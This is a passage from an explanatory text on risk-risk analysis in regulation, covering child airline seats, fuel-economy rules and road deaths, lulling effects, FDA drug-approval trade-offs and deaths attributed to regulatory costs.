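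Looking for a real episode was a good idea, but this comparison could not have found the effect. If 5.4 per cent of families switched, they would give up about 350,000 infant boardings a year, and road deaths would rise by about 0.7 a year on the 2003 estimates. That increase would be undetectable in a total of around 500, which varies by more than 20 from year to year by chance alone. Child road deaths were also already falling for other reasons, which is the before-and-after problem covered in the discussion of baselines. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared the months after the attacks with the same months in earlier years and estimated that about 1,500 more Americans of all ages died on the roads because people avoided flying. Those people were responding to fear rather than ticket prices, but his estimate shows that travellers do replace flights with drives.

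The NTSB staff also argued, without relying on numbers, that airlines make passengers stow a bag that weighs as much as a baby, and that nobody would exempt people over 80 from wearing a seat belt. This is a reasonable point about equal protection, but it leaves out everyone who isn't on the plane. In a journal editorial, Bishai (2003) contrasted identifiable tragedies in the air with a larger number of predictable car crashes.

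The FAA changed its mind twice. In a 1995 report to Congress, it opposed a child-seat mandate, estimating that one would lead to 82 more deaths over ten years. A few years later its head, Jane Garvey, promised to require child seats because it was "the right thing to do". Reason's *Little Restraint*, an opinion column, complained that she never explained what had happened to the agency's worry about driving. In August 2005 the FAA announced that it would not impose the rule, and its 2011 paper confirmed that position. It still encourages parents to use child seats.

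Letting families use an empty neighbouring seat for free was a better option than either a mandate or doing nothing. Newman and colleagues report that the FAA had modelled this option and found it far superior to a mandate. Parents who pay nothing extra have no reason to drive instead, but the option doesn't protect children on full flights.

### Fuel economy and lighter cars

In the longer-running dispute over American fuel-economy standards, forecasts depend on how carmakers behave as well as drivers. In 1975 Congress told the government to set average miles per gallon for new cars at the "maximum feasible" level. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which also regulates vehicle safety, sets the standards. A carmaker can meet a stricter standard by improving engines or by making cars lighter, and a lighter car protects its occupants less in a collision with a heavier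 one.

In 1989, John Graham and the economist Robert Crandall estimated that fuel-economy standards had made cars about 500 pounds lighter. They expected this to cause 2,200 to 3,900 extra deaths over ten years among people in that year's models. NHTSA nevertheless refused to relax the standard of 27.5 miles per gallon for 1990 cars, and denied that keeping it would reduce safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group, challenged the decision.

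In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. NHTSA* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the agency. The judges held that NHTSA had avoided the question, and that a government that prices people out of large cars owes them "reasonable candor". They did not find that the standard killed people. NHTSA kept the standard and explained its decision more fully, and the court upheld that decision in 1995.

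In 2002 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated that lighter and smaller cars had probably led to between 1,300 and 2,600 additional deaths in 1993. It attributed only part of the reduction in weight to fuel-economy standards, since petrol prices had also led people to buy smaller cars. Two members dissented, arguing that nobody knew how weight affected safety across all vehicles.

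Their doubt was justified. A heavy car protects its own occupants but does more damage to whatever it hits, so total deaths depend on both the average weight of cars and the differences between them. In a 2017 working paper, Antonio Bento, Kenneth Gillingham and Kevin Roth estimated that fuel economy standards had lowered the average weight, which reduced deaths, and widened the spread of weights, which increased them. The first effect was larger, so on balance the standards saved lives. This result depends on a statistical model of what carmakers would have built without the standards, but it shows that an analyst can't tell whether the standards reduce or increase deaths just by asking whether small cars are dangerous.

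### Three ways a standard can affect road deaths

Official forecasts now cover more than vehicle weight. An NHTSA impact analysis has separate sections on lighter vehicles, sales and scrappage, and the *rebound effect*, which is the extra driving people do when fuel costs less per mile.

A rebound of 10 per cent means that a 10 per cent fall in the fuel cost of a mile leads to 1 per cent more driving. Suppose a fuel-economy standard raises a fleet in which 10,000 people die each year from 35 to 50 miles per gallon. Fuel for each mile then costs 30 per cent less. With a rebound of 10 per cent, people drive 3 per cent more, and if the danger of each mile stays the same, 300 more die each year. With a rebound of 20 per cent, 600 more die. If carmakers also prevent 400 deaths a year by making the heaviest trucks lighter, the standard saves 100 lives a year on net at a rebound of 10 per cent but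 adds 200 deaths at 20 per cent. The two effects cancel out at a rebound of about 13 per cent (400 ÷ 3,000).

Sales and scrappage matter because a stricter standard can make new cars more expensive. Some people then keep their old cars longer, and old cars protect their occupants less well. The economist Howard Gruenspecht described this effect for emission rules in 1982. NHTSA has reported that a driver in a crash is about 71 per cent more likely to die in a car at least 18 years old than in one no more than three years old. Some of that gap comes from who drives old cars and where they drive them, so replacing the cars would not remove all of it.

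### How the forecasts changed

In 2012, under President Obama, NHTSA tightened the fuel economy standards and forecast slightly fewer deaths. It assumed that carmakers would remove weight mainly from large vehicles and leave the smallest cars alone. Carmakers had some reason to do this, because by then a vehicle with a larger footprint (the area between its wheels) had an easier target, so shrinking a car no longer helped them comply. But no rule required them to leave the smallest cars alone.

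In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed to freeze fuel-economy standards and forecast that this would prevent 12,700 deaths over the lifetimes of the cars affected. Very little of this came from avoiding lighter cars. About half came from the rebound effect, since people would drive less if their cars were less efficient and cost more to run. The agency had doubled its assumed rebound from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the rest came from a new model of how soon people scrap old cars.

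Bento, Gillingham and colleagues criticised the proposal in *Science* that December because the government's model predicted about six million fewer cars in 2029 under looser standards than under stricter ones. This contradicts basic economics, because if new cars get cheaper, people should own at least as many cars as before. In the model, the smaller fleet drove fewer miles and so had fewer fatal crashes. Much of the safety benefit that the agency attributed to people moving into newer cars came from this error in fleet size.

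The final rule in 2020 raised the standards by 1.5 per cent a year instead of freezing them. The agency also corrected the model so that total driving stayed the same under every option, apart from the rebound effect. Its forecast fell to about 3,300 deaths avoided. About 2,600 of these, or 80 per cent, would come from people driving less, and about 700 from newer cars and changes in weight. But NHTSA's public fact sheet, *SAFE Vehicles Rule*, attributes all 3,300 to "making newer, safer, cleaner cars more affordable".

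| Rule | Change in standards | Official forecast of road deaths | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Tighter | Slightly fewer | Lighter trucks and other large vehicles |
| 2018 (proposal) | Looser | 12,700 fewer | Less driving, and a smaller and newer fleet |
| 2020 | Looser | About 3,300 fewer | Less driving |
| 2026 | Looser | 1,900 fewer | New-car sales, according to the department |

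Under President Biden, NHTSA returned to a rebound of 10 per cent and tightened the standards again in 2022 and 2024.

### The 2026 rule

NHTSA signed its latest rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), on 25 September. According to the National Law Review, it lowers the fuel-economy average for 2031 models to 34.9 miles per gallon, from 49.3 under the 2024 standards (press reports give the old figure as 50.4). In *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative*, the U.S. Department of Transportation predicts that the rule will save 1,900 lives and prevent more than 300,000 serious injuries "by encouraging new car sales".

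This forecast about buyers depends on several steps. Carmakers must save money by building less efficient cars and pass the saving on. Buyers must then buy more new cars, and those purchases must take old cars off the road. Boston 25 News' *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over eased vehicle fuel economy rules* reports that experts doubt the early steps, because looser standards do not necessarily make cars cheaper or increase sales.

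A break-even calculation shows how uncertain the sales forecast is. The department expects new cars to cost $1,300 less on average. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year uses about 343 gallons at 35 miles per gallon and 240 at 50. At the recent price of about $4.50 a gallon, the extra 103 gallons cost $463 a year, which cancels the saving after 2.8 years. Buyers who consider more years of fuel costs than that will find the less efficient car a worse deal, and the rule could reduce sales. In several past rules, NHTSA assumed that buyers consider about two and a half years of fuel costs, which is close to the break-even point. If fuel cost $3 a gallon, the saving would last 4.2 years and the department's forecast would be more plausible. These figures are rough, because cars use more fuel on real roads than in official tests and the two averages do not describe any particular pair of cars.

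The baseline is uncertain too. The National Law Review notes that Congress has already cut the penalty for missing the standards to zero. If carmakers would have ignored the stricter standards anyway, loosening them changes little, and a forecast that assumes full compliance overstates both the lives saved and the fuel wasted. The rule also changes the standards for model years back to 2022. Drivers already own most of those cars, so the change cannot make them heavier or cheaper.

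Even if the 1,900 is right, it leaves out any deaths from the extra air pollution caused by burning more petrol. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025), published with the proposal for this rule, estimated the health benefits that people would lose because of increased pollutants. A net-risk test would subtract any extra deaths from pollution to find whether the rule saves lives overall. The 1,900 is also small compared with total road deaths. Nearly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so it would be about half a per cent of the deaths in a single decade, and less over a longer period.

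At least three lawsuits followed within a week (Los Angeles Times, *California leads lawsuit challenging Trump’s rollback of fuel economy rules*, 2026). A California-led coalition of 26 states, counties and cities sued in the federal appeals court in Massachusetts, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in New York. The Sierra Club and several other groups filed another suit.

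Their main claim is that the new standards are below the "maximum feasible" level, partly because NHTSA left electric cars out of the fleet from which it calculates how much carmakers can improve. A statute stops the agency from considering electric cars' fuel economy when it sets the standards, and the two sides disagree about whether this prohibition covers electric cars that people already own. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Rollback* (2026), earlier administrations, including Trump's first, counted them.

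The California Attorney General also calls the agency's analyses of sales, fleet turnover and vehicle safety defective. He says the agency is trying to obscure nearly $220 billion in lost fuel savings. He is a party to the case, so his description is not neutral. But after the 1992 decision, the agency can expect judges to ask for a candid account of safety, and this time the side that wants looser standards has to defend its safety claim.

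### When protection makes people less careful

Drivers may also respond to how safe they feel. In the late 1960s, federal rules began to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other protection in new cars. Engineering studies suggested these would cut deaths among car occupants by about a fifth. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that the rules had not reduced road deaths at all, because drivers who felt protected took more risks. He thought some of the danger had moved from people in cars to pedestrians. His claim is the strongest version of the lulling effect, in which drivers' reduced caution cancels the whole benefit.

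Peltzman could not observe what drivers would have done without the rules, so he fitted a model to deaths between 1947 and 1965 and used it to forecast the following years. He found that actual deaths were no lower than the forecast, but his conclusion depends on the forecast being accurate. Critics pointed out that he had not properly separated the cars covered by the rules from other vehicles, including motorcycles, which were becoming more popular and are much more dangerous.

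We can calculate how much more careless drivers would have to become to cancel the benefit of seat belts. A seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death in a crash by about 45 per cent. Suppose that crashes kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians and cyclists, and everyone in a car starts wearing a belt. If driving does not change, deaths fall from 100 to 64 (80 × 0.55 + 20). Crashes would have to rise by 56 per cent to bring deaths back to 100 (100 ÷ 64 ≈ 1.56). A smaller rise would still shift some risk to people outside cars. If crashes rise by 10 per cent, total deaths fall to about 70, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rise from 20 to 22.

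Later studies found no rise close to 56 per cent. Crandall and Graham re-examined the safety rules in 1984 and concluded that any loss of caution was small compared with the protection the rules gave. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state seat-belt laws in 2003 and found that belts reduced deaths. They found no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless, but belts still saved fewer lives than the government had estimated, so official forecasts can be too optimistic even without a lulling effect.

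Antilock brakes support Peltzman's argument better than seat belts do. They let a driver steer while braking hard, and tests on closed tracks were promising. But in a comparison of Munich taxis in the 1980s, those with antilock brakes had about as many crashes as those without, and observers judged that their drivers drove less carefully. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working on an ordinary day, but they don't notice a seat belt's effect until a crash. In a 2000 review in *Injury Prevention*, James Hedlund argued that people are likely to compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects what they do, and they have both a reason and the freedom to behave differently.

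Childproof medicine caps led to a similar disagreement. Kip Viscusi, who introduced the term "lulling effect", argued in 1984 that parents had become less careful with medicines, or left the caps off because they were hard to open. He found no clear reduction in aspirin poisonings due to the caps, and a rise in poisonings from some other painkillers. In a 1996 *JAMA* article, Gregory Rodgers of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the agency that regulates the caps, estimated that they had cut the rate of child deaths from oral prescription medicines by about 45 per cent. The two studies covered different medicines and outcomes, so both could be partly right, but together they don't support the idea that lulling usually cancels the benefit of protection.

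The less protection a device gives, the smaller the lulling effect needed to cancel its benefit. If a device prevents only 5 per cent of deaths in crashes, a rise of about 5 per cent in crashes is enough, whereas a good seat belt would still reduce deaths overall despite the same rise.

### Warning signs in a behavioural forecast

A forecast deserves suspicion if changing one uncertain number within its plausible range would reverse the forecast's sign. For child seats, on the FAA's 2011 figures, the sign reverses when about 0.2 per cent of families switch to driving. The agency expected 14 per cent to switch, so even a very poor estimate would get the sign right. In the example of the more efficient fleet, the break-even rebound is 13 per cent and official estimates have been 10 and 20 per cent, so the analyst does not know whether the standard saves lives.

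An estimate that changes with the government is also a bad sign. NHTSA used a rebound of 10 per cent under Obama, 20 per cent under Trump and 10 per cent under Biden. Published estimates range from almost nothing to well over 20 per cent, so each administration could cite research for its choice, and neither choice proves bad faith. But the pattern suggests that the evidence was too weak to settle the number and that policy preferences may have determined the choice. The remedy is to show the result for each plausible value. NHTSA's 2025 analysis includes a chapter on alternative assumptions, but the U.S. Department of Transportation announced one number for lives saved and no range.

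The source of the benefit matters too. NHTSA expected in 2020 that most of the avoided deaths would come from people making fewer trips because driving cost more. Making cars uncomfortable would save lives in the same way. A net-risk test counts the avoided deaths, which are real, but not the lost trips, so it will tend to favour any policy that makes a risky activity less attractive. NHTSA's 2018 cost-benefit analysis accounted for the trips by assuming that drivers who choose an extra trip value it at least as much as the risk they take, and it cancelled that value against the risk. NHTSA still included these deaths in the total of 12,700 avoided deaths that it gave the public.

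An analyst can avoid this by reporting such deaths on a separate line and grouping them by who took the risk. A driver who gives up a trip loses something in exchange for safety, but a pedestrian the driver would have hit becomes safer without giving up anything. The case for counting the pedestrian's death in full is therefore much stronger.

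## Counting the harm of waiting, as in drug approval

Predicting how people will respond to a rule leaves out what happens while the regulator is still deciding. People can die during that time, as they might during a wait for safer automated cars. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, and their records are good enough to measure some of the losses.

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that is harmful or useless (a Type I error) or by rejecting or delaying one that works (a Type II error). Sunstein calls the benefits patients lose through Type II errors "opportunity benefits".

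### Why one error is easier to see

If an approved drug injures someone, there is a patient, a prescription and often a doctor who suspects a link. But patients who die waiting for a good drug die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them it would have saved. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary published by the free-market foundation FEE, describes the victims of delay as lying in an "invisible graveyard" and argues that the FDA therefore has more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one.

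A controlled trial can help count the otherwise hidden deaths caused by delay. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of AZT, the first effective AIDS drug, after 19 patients on a placebo had died and only one on the drug. That gave a rough idea of how many more patients would die with each further month of waiting, and the FDA approved AZT in March 1987. Patients can also draw attention to the harm of delay themselves, as AIDS activists did in October 1988 when they besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to other treatments.

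Approving a bad drug can also kill people without anyone noticing. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can lead to sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Doctors had missed the danger because heart patients often die even without the drugs.

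### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Thalidomide caused an injury that was hard to overlook. It was a sedative, sold in West Germany from 1957, that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. The law then let a company start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected.

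Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked thalidomide to nerve damage, and she asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, but it had none. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors connected it to severe limb defects. Thalidomide had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The official American count was 17, and some of those cases came from samples Merrell had given to more than a thousand doctors.

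Kelsey did not predict the limb defects. Waiting worked because evidence kept arriving from countries that already sold thalidomide, and it did little harm because patients had other sedatives. A delay is less useful if nobody is learning anything in the meantime, and it does more harm if patients have no alternative.

In October 1962 Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had approved it, and required them to show through well-controlled studies that it worked. Proof of effectiveness was the most demanding new requirement, even though the problem with thalidomide had been safety.

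### The drug lag

Critics soon argued that the new law was keeping good drugs from Americans. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs that reached the American and British markets between 1962 and 1971. He reported in 1973 that nearly four times as many drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. Drugs available in both countries had usually reached Britain first. People called this gap the *drug lag*.

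Wardell's comparison shows that Americans waited longer for new drugs, but it doesn't measure how many people died because of the delay. Some of the missing drugs were no better than those Americans already had, and some were dangerous. Critics of the FDA had said that practolol, a British heart drug, could save thousands of American lives, but in the mid-1970s doctors found that it could severely damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen.

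Also in 1973, Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 law with the forecasting method he would later apply to car safety. He forecast about 40 new drugs a year without the law, and the actual number was about 16. To test whether the law had kept useless drugs off the market, he checked whether new drugs held their sales as doctors gained experience with them. They held them about as well before the law as after it, so he concluded that the law had screened out few useless drugs. He estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

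Both parts of his estimate are open to challenge. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, so part of the drop would have happened anyway. Many of the earlier drugs were also minor variations on existing ones, so although the number of new drugs fell by more than half, their benefit may have fallen less. Sales are also a poor measure of whether a drug works. When the FDA, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed about 3,400 products that had gone on sale between 1938 and 1962, it judged about three in ten to be ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

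In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made a better comparison by measuring how many new drugs companies produced per dollar of research in the United States and in Britain, which had no similar requirement to prove effectiveness for most of the 1960s. Over that decade, output per dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The British fall suggests that much of the American decline had causes other than the American law. The rest could be due to the law, although the two countries differed in other ways.

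The lag later disappeared. Downing and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012 that, over the previous decade, nearly two-thirds of the new drugs available in both the United States and Europe had reached Americans first.

### The expected harm of a standard of proof

A regulator can compare the two errors by adding up the expected harm from each:

expected harm = (probability the drug is bad) × (chance of approving it if bad) × (harm it would do) + (probability the drug is good) × (chance of rejecting it if good) × (benefit lost)

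If the regulator delays a good drug instead of rejecting it, the last two terms become the length of the delay and the benefit lost per year.

Suppose a drug has an even chance of working. A bad drug would kill 100 people a year for the two years it takes to discover the harm and withdraw it, or 200 in all. A good drug would save 100 lives a year for ten years if the disease is severe, or 2 lives a year if it is mild. With the same trial data, a strict standard would approve 2.5 per cent of bad drugs and reject 20 per cent of good ones, while a looser standard would approve 15 per cent of bad drugs and reject 4 per cent of good ones.

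| Expected deaths | Strict standard | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease (1,000 lives at stake) | 2.5 + 100 = 102.5 | 15 + 20 = 35 |
| Mild disease (20 lives at stake) | 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 | 15 + 0.4 = 15.4 |

The looser standard is much better for the severe disease and much worse for the mild one, even though the evidence and the drug's danger are the same in both cases.

Sunstein's test for whether an investigation is worthwhile also gives different results for the two diseases. For the severe disease, the delay from a year's study would cause an expected 50 deaths (0.5 × 1 × 100), more than the 35 that even a perfect study could prevent. For the mild disease, the delay would cause one expected death, so the study is worthwhile if it prevents more than about a quarter of the 4.5 deaths otherwise expected.

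### The best threshold for different diseases

American regulators usually accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass a trial by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would minimise expected harm to patients. It was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

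The method is easiest to follow in an earlier working paper with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015). They express the result of a trial as a score. A useless drug scores 0 on average, and an effective one scores *d*, which grows with the size of its effect and with the number of patients. The best pass mark is

*d*/2 − ln(*R*)/*d*

where *R* is the expected cost of rejecting the drug (the probability that it works times the harm of losing it) divided by the expected cost of approving it (the probability that it doesn't work times the harm it does). If the two costs are equal, *R* is 1, its logarithm is zero and the pass mark is halfway between the two average scores. As the disease gets worse, *R* rises, the pass mark falls and more useless drugs get through.

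One analysis of drug approval used American data on harm from medical treatment to set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 1 is death. It measured the harm of rejecting an effective drug by the severity of the disease on the same scale, given the treatments available in 2010. It assumed an even chance that a drug works. It also counted harm during the trial, because each extra patient delays the result for everyone else. The method therefore determines both the size of the trial and how strong the result must be for approval.

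| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The figure for HIV is close to the usual 2.5 per cent because good treatments existed by 2010. In 1986, before AZT, it would have been far higher.

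The strict thresholds at the bottom of the table depend on large trials. A conventional trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting the same effect needs 1,345 patients in each group. At that size, the formula gives thresholds of about 18 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 4.2 per cent for prostate cancer, so 2.5 per cent would be too strict for both. That threshold would be best only if approving a useless drug did about three times as much harm per patient as rejecting an effective one.

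Two assumptions raise the thresholds for severe diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the whole burden of a disease as the loss from rejecting a drug, though few drugs remove all of it, and they assume that a candidate drug has a 50 per cent chance of working. If an effective drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best threshold in the conventional trial would fall from 18 to about 5 per cent. If, in addition, only one candidate in ten worked, it would fall to about 1 per cent, which is stricter than the usual rule. Raising the assumed chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent would increase their own figure for pancreatic cancer from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent.

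The evidence therefore supports their general point, that one threshold cannot suit every disease, much better than it supports any particular threshold. A looser threshold might also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs. A submitted drug would then be less likely to work, which would justify a stricter threshold.

### Whether faster review cost lives

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which required companies to pay fees that the FDA used to hire more reviewers. The agency had to review nine out of ten applications by a deadline, which is now six months for drugs that offer a significant improvement and ten months for most others. According to Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and the law accounted for about two-thirds of the fall.

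Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that getting drugs sooner had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000 years. To get that upper limit, they blamed the law for every drug that companies had submitted under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and assumed that those drugs had helped nobody.

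The ceiling is generous in those ways, but it covers only withdrawn drugs and leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. The saving is also an economic gain converted into years of life, not a count of patients who survived. Even so, the true loss would have to be more than three times the ceiling to cancel the lowest estimate of the gain (180 ÷ 56 ≈ 3.2). The margin is smaller in dollars. Philipson and Sun estimate that faster review gained $18–31 billion and cost up to $16.6 billion in safety.

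In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Chattopadhyay and other colleagues, found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. For drugs with a six-month deadline, the chance of approval in the sixth month was eight times that in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the law set these deadlines, there was no similar pattern in those months.

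Carpenter and colleagues then compared 337 drugs from 1993 onwards. Those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving the agency's most serious type of warning, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Multiplying the odds by 3.27 would raise a 5 per cent risk to about 15 per cent. They suggest that reviewers ran out of time to settle the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks.

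FDA officials have disputed this work from the start. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter acknowledged errors in an earlier version in 2008. His corrected figures still showed severe safety problems in 15 per cent of drugs approved near a deadline, against 5 per cent of the others. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argue that the 2012 data also contain clear errors and that the analysis leaves out obvious differences between the drugs. Drugs that are difficult to review may be approved close to the deadline and also be more likely to cause safety problems later. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience, but these adjustments cannot account for everything a reviewer sees in an application.

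In a broader 2017 study in *JAMA*, Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety notice. These events were nearly twice as frequent for products approved close to a deadline, which supports Carpenter. But they were less than half as frequent for products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days.

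That last result counts against the idea that speed is dangerous in itself. Many quickly approved drugs may have had clear evidence, whereas rushing to finish a difficult review is riskier. This also explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Philipson and colleagues estimated the effect of the whole law, including the extra reviewers, and found a net gain. Carpenter and colleagues examined one part of it and found a cost, but accepted that deadlines could still do more good than harm. Both can be right. If they are, the remedy is to give reviewers more staff or let them extend hard cases, not to return to the slow reviews of the 1980s.

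### How the FDA weighs the errors now

Since 2012 the FDA has used a benefit-risk framework, a structured summary of the reasons for each decision. Reviewers describe the severity of the condition, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits and risks, and the uncertainties in each. These are mostly the inputs to the expected-harm formula, but reviewers do not have to put numbers on them or combine them. This leaves room for judgement and makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the agency treats similar diseases alike.

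In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial data with earlier evidence about how likely a drug is to work. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), points out that the guidance's first approach still calibrates the trial to the usual false-positive rate. A company using this approach could include more information, but the evidence threshold would not change with the severity of the disease.

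A larger change followed in February. BioSpace's *It’s Official* (2026) reports that the FDA would by default require one well-controlled trial instead of two, plus supporting evidence from sources such as animal studies or related drugs. Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard* reports that out of 10,000 useless drugs, about 250 would pass one trial and about six would pass two.

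The change also lets more good drugs through. If a good drug has a 90 per cent chance of passing each trial, it has an 81 per cent chance of passing two. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs and half of them work. Requiring one trial instead of two lets through 45 more good drugs and about 12 more useless ones. If only a tenth of the 1,000 work, it lets through 9 more good drugs and about 22 more useless ones. The supporting evidence matters most in the second case, where it has to screen out more of the useless drugs that a second trial would have caught.

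This arithmetic overstates how much the policy changes past practice. The FDA has had legal authority to accept a single trial since 1997, and BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports that 66 per cent of the new drugs approved in 2024 relied on one. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had been the most common number of supporting studies since 2017. The agency can still ask for a second trial, for instance when it isn't clear how a drug works. But Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the FDA now has to explain why one trial isn't enough, whereas previously the company had to explain why it was.

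The agency is also trying to speed up drug development and approval. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, under which it aims to finish reviews in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. A year later, FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) presented steps to speed up trials. It is too early to judge the effect on safety, because problems can take years to appear. In the 2017 study by Downing and colleagues, the first one typically appeared about four years after approval.

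### Staged approval and withdrawal

Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. A regulator can reduce both by approving a drug in stages and continuing to collect evidence.

Trials before approval are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a drug kills one in every 10,000 people who take it. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of including one such death. If a million people then take the drug, it kills about 100. If the regulator first allows it only for the 100,000 patients who need it most, and monitoring then reveals the danger, the drug kills about 10. Those patients also get the drug's benefit without waiting for a much larger trial.

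The FDA has had a version of this, called accelerated approval, since 1992. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, that is likely to predict longer or better life but doesn't prove it. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial doesn't confirm it. This trial matters because a drug can improve a surrogate endpoint and still harm patients, as encainide and flecainide did when they improved heart rhythm but increased deaths.

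Withdrawing a drug can take years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval and to withdraw drugs faster.

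Regulators can also skip the staged route. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 *JAMA* study of cancer drugs over the past two decades, which found that most approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. Regular approval does not carry the same duty to confirm the benefit, so patients get early access without the check that should come with it.

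Monitoring also has limits, especially when a drug raises the risk of a disease that is already common. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for more than five years before withdrawing it in 2004. Individual doctors could not tell a heart attack caused by Vioxx from any other, and it took a controlled trial, testing the drug for a different purpose, to establish that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks.

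Despite these failures, drug regulators can tolerate some mistakes. They make similar decisions dozens of times a year, so researchers can measure how often those decisions are wrong. Regulators can also require tests on a few thousand volunteers before millions of people take a drug, monitor patients after approval, and withdraw the drug if it turns out to be harmful.

Monitoring and withdrawal limit the damage from a wrong approval. In the worked example, the regulator withdrew a bad drug after two years, which limited the deaths to 200. For the severe disease, the looser standard is still better only if a bad drug would kill fewer than 1,280 people before its withdrawal (0.16 × 1,000 ÷ 0.125).

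Monitoring a product and withdrawing it can't protect against an irreversible catastrophe, because monitoring would detect the error too late and withdrawal wouldn't undo the harm. The regulator then has to count the whole loss, not just the deaths before a correction, so a strict standard can be best even if many people die because of the delay. The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe caused by delay.

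## Counting deaths caused by the cost of a rule

Health-health analysis counts deaths that occur because the cost of a rule lowers people's incomes. The people who die may never have faced the hazard the rule covers, whereas a slow drug review harms people who need that drug.

The argument rests on Wildavsky's claim that "richer is safer". People with more money can buy safer cars, move to safer areas and see a doctor sooner. Sunstein gives the example of smoke detectors, which poorer households are less likely to have. He adds that poverty causes stress, which may damage health. When a rule raises a company's costs, the company charges its customers more or pays its workers less, which leaves them less to spend on staying safe.

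### The 1992 letter

In February 1992 OSHA sent OMB a draft rule on air contaminants in construction, maritime work and farming. GAO's *Risk-Risk Analysis* (1992) reports that OSHA expected it to prevent between 8 and 13 deaths and about 31,000 illnesses a year, at a cost of up to $163 million a year. On 10 March James MacRae, acting head of the OMB office that reviews regulations, suspended his review. He cited an estimate that every $7.5 million of regulatory cost may cause one death, which implied:

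$163 million ÷ $7.5 million ≈ 22 deaths a year

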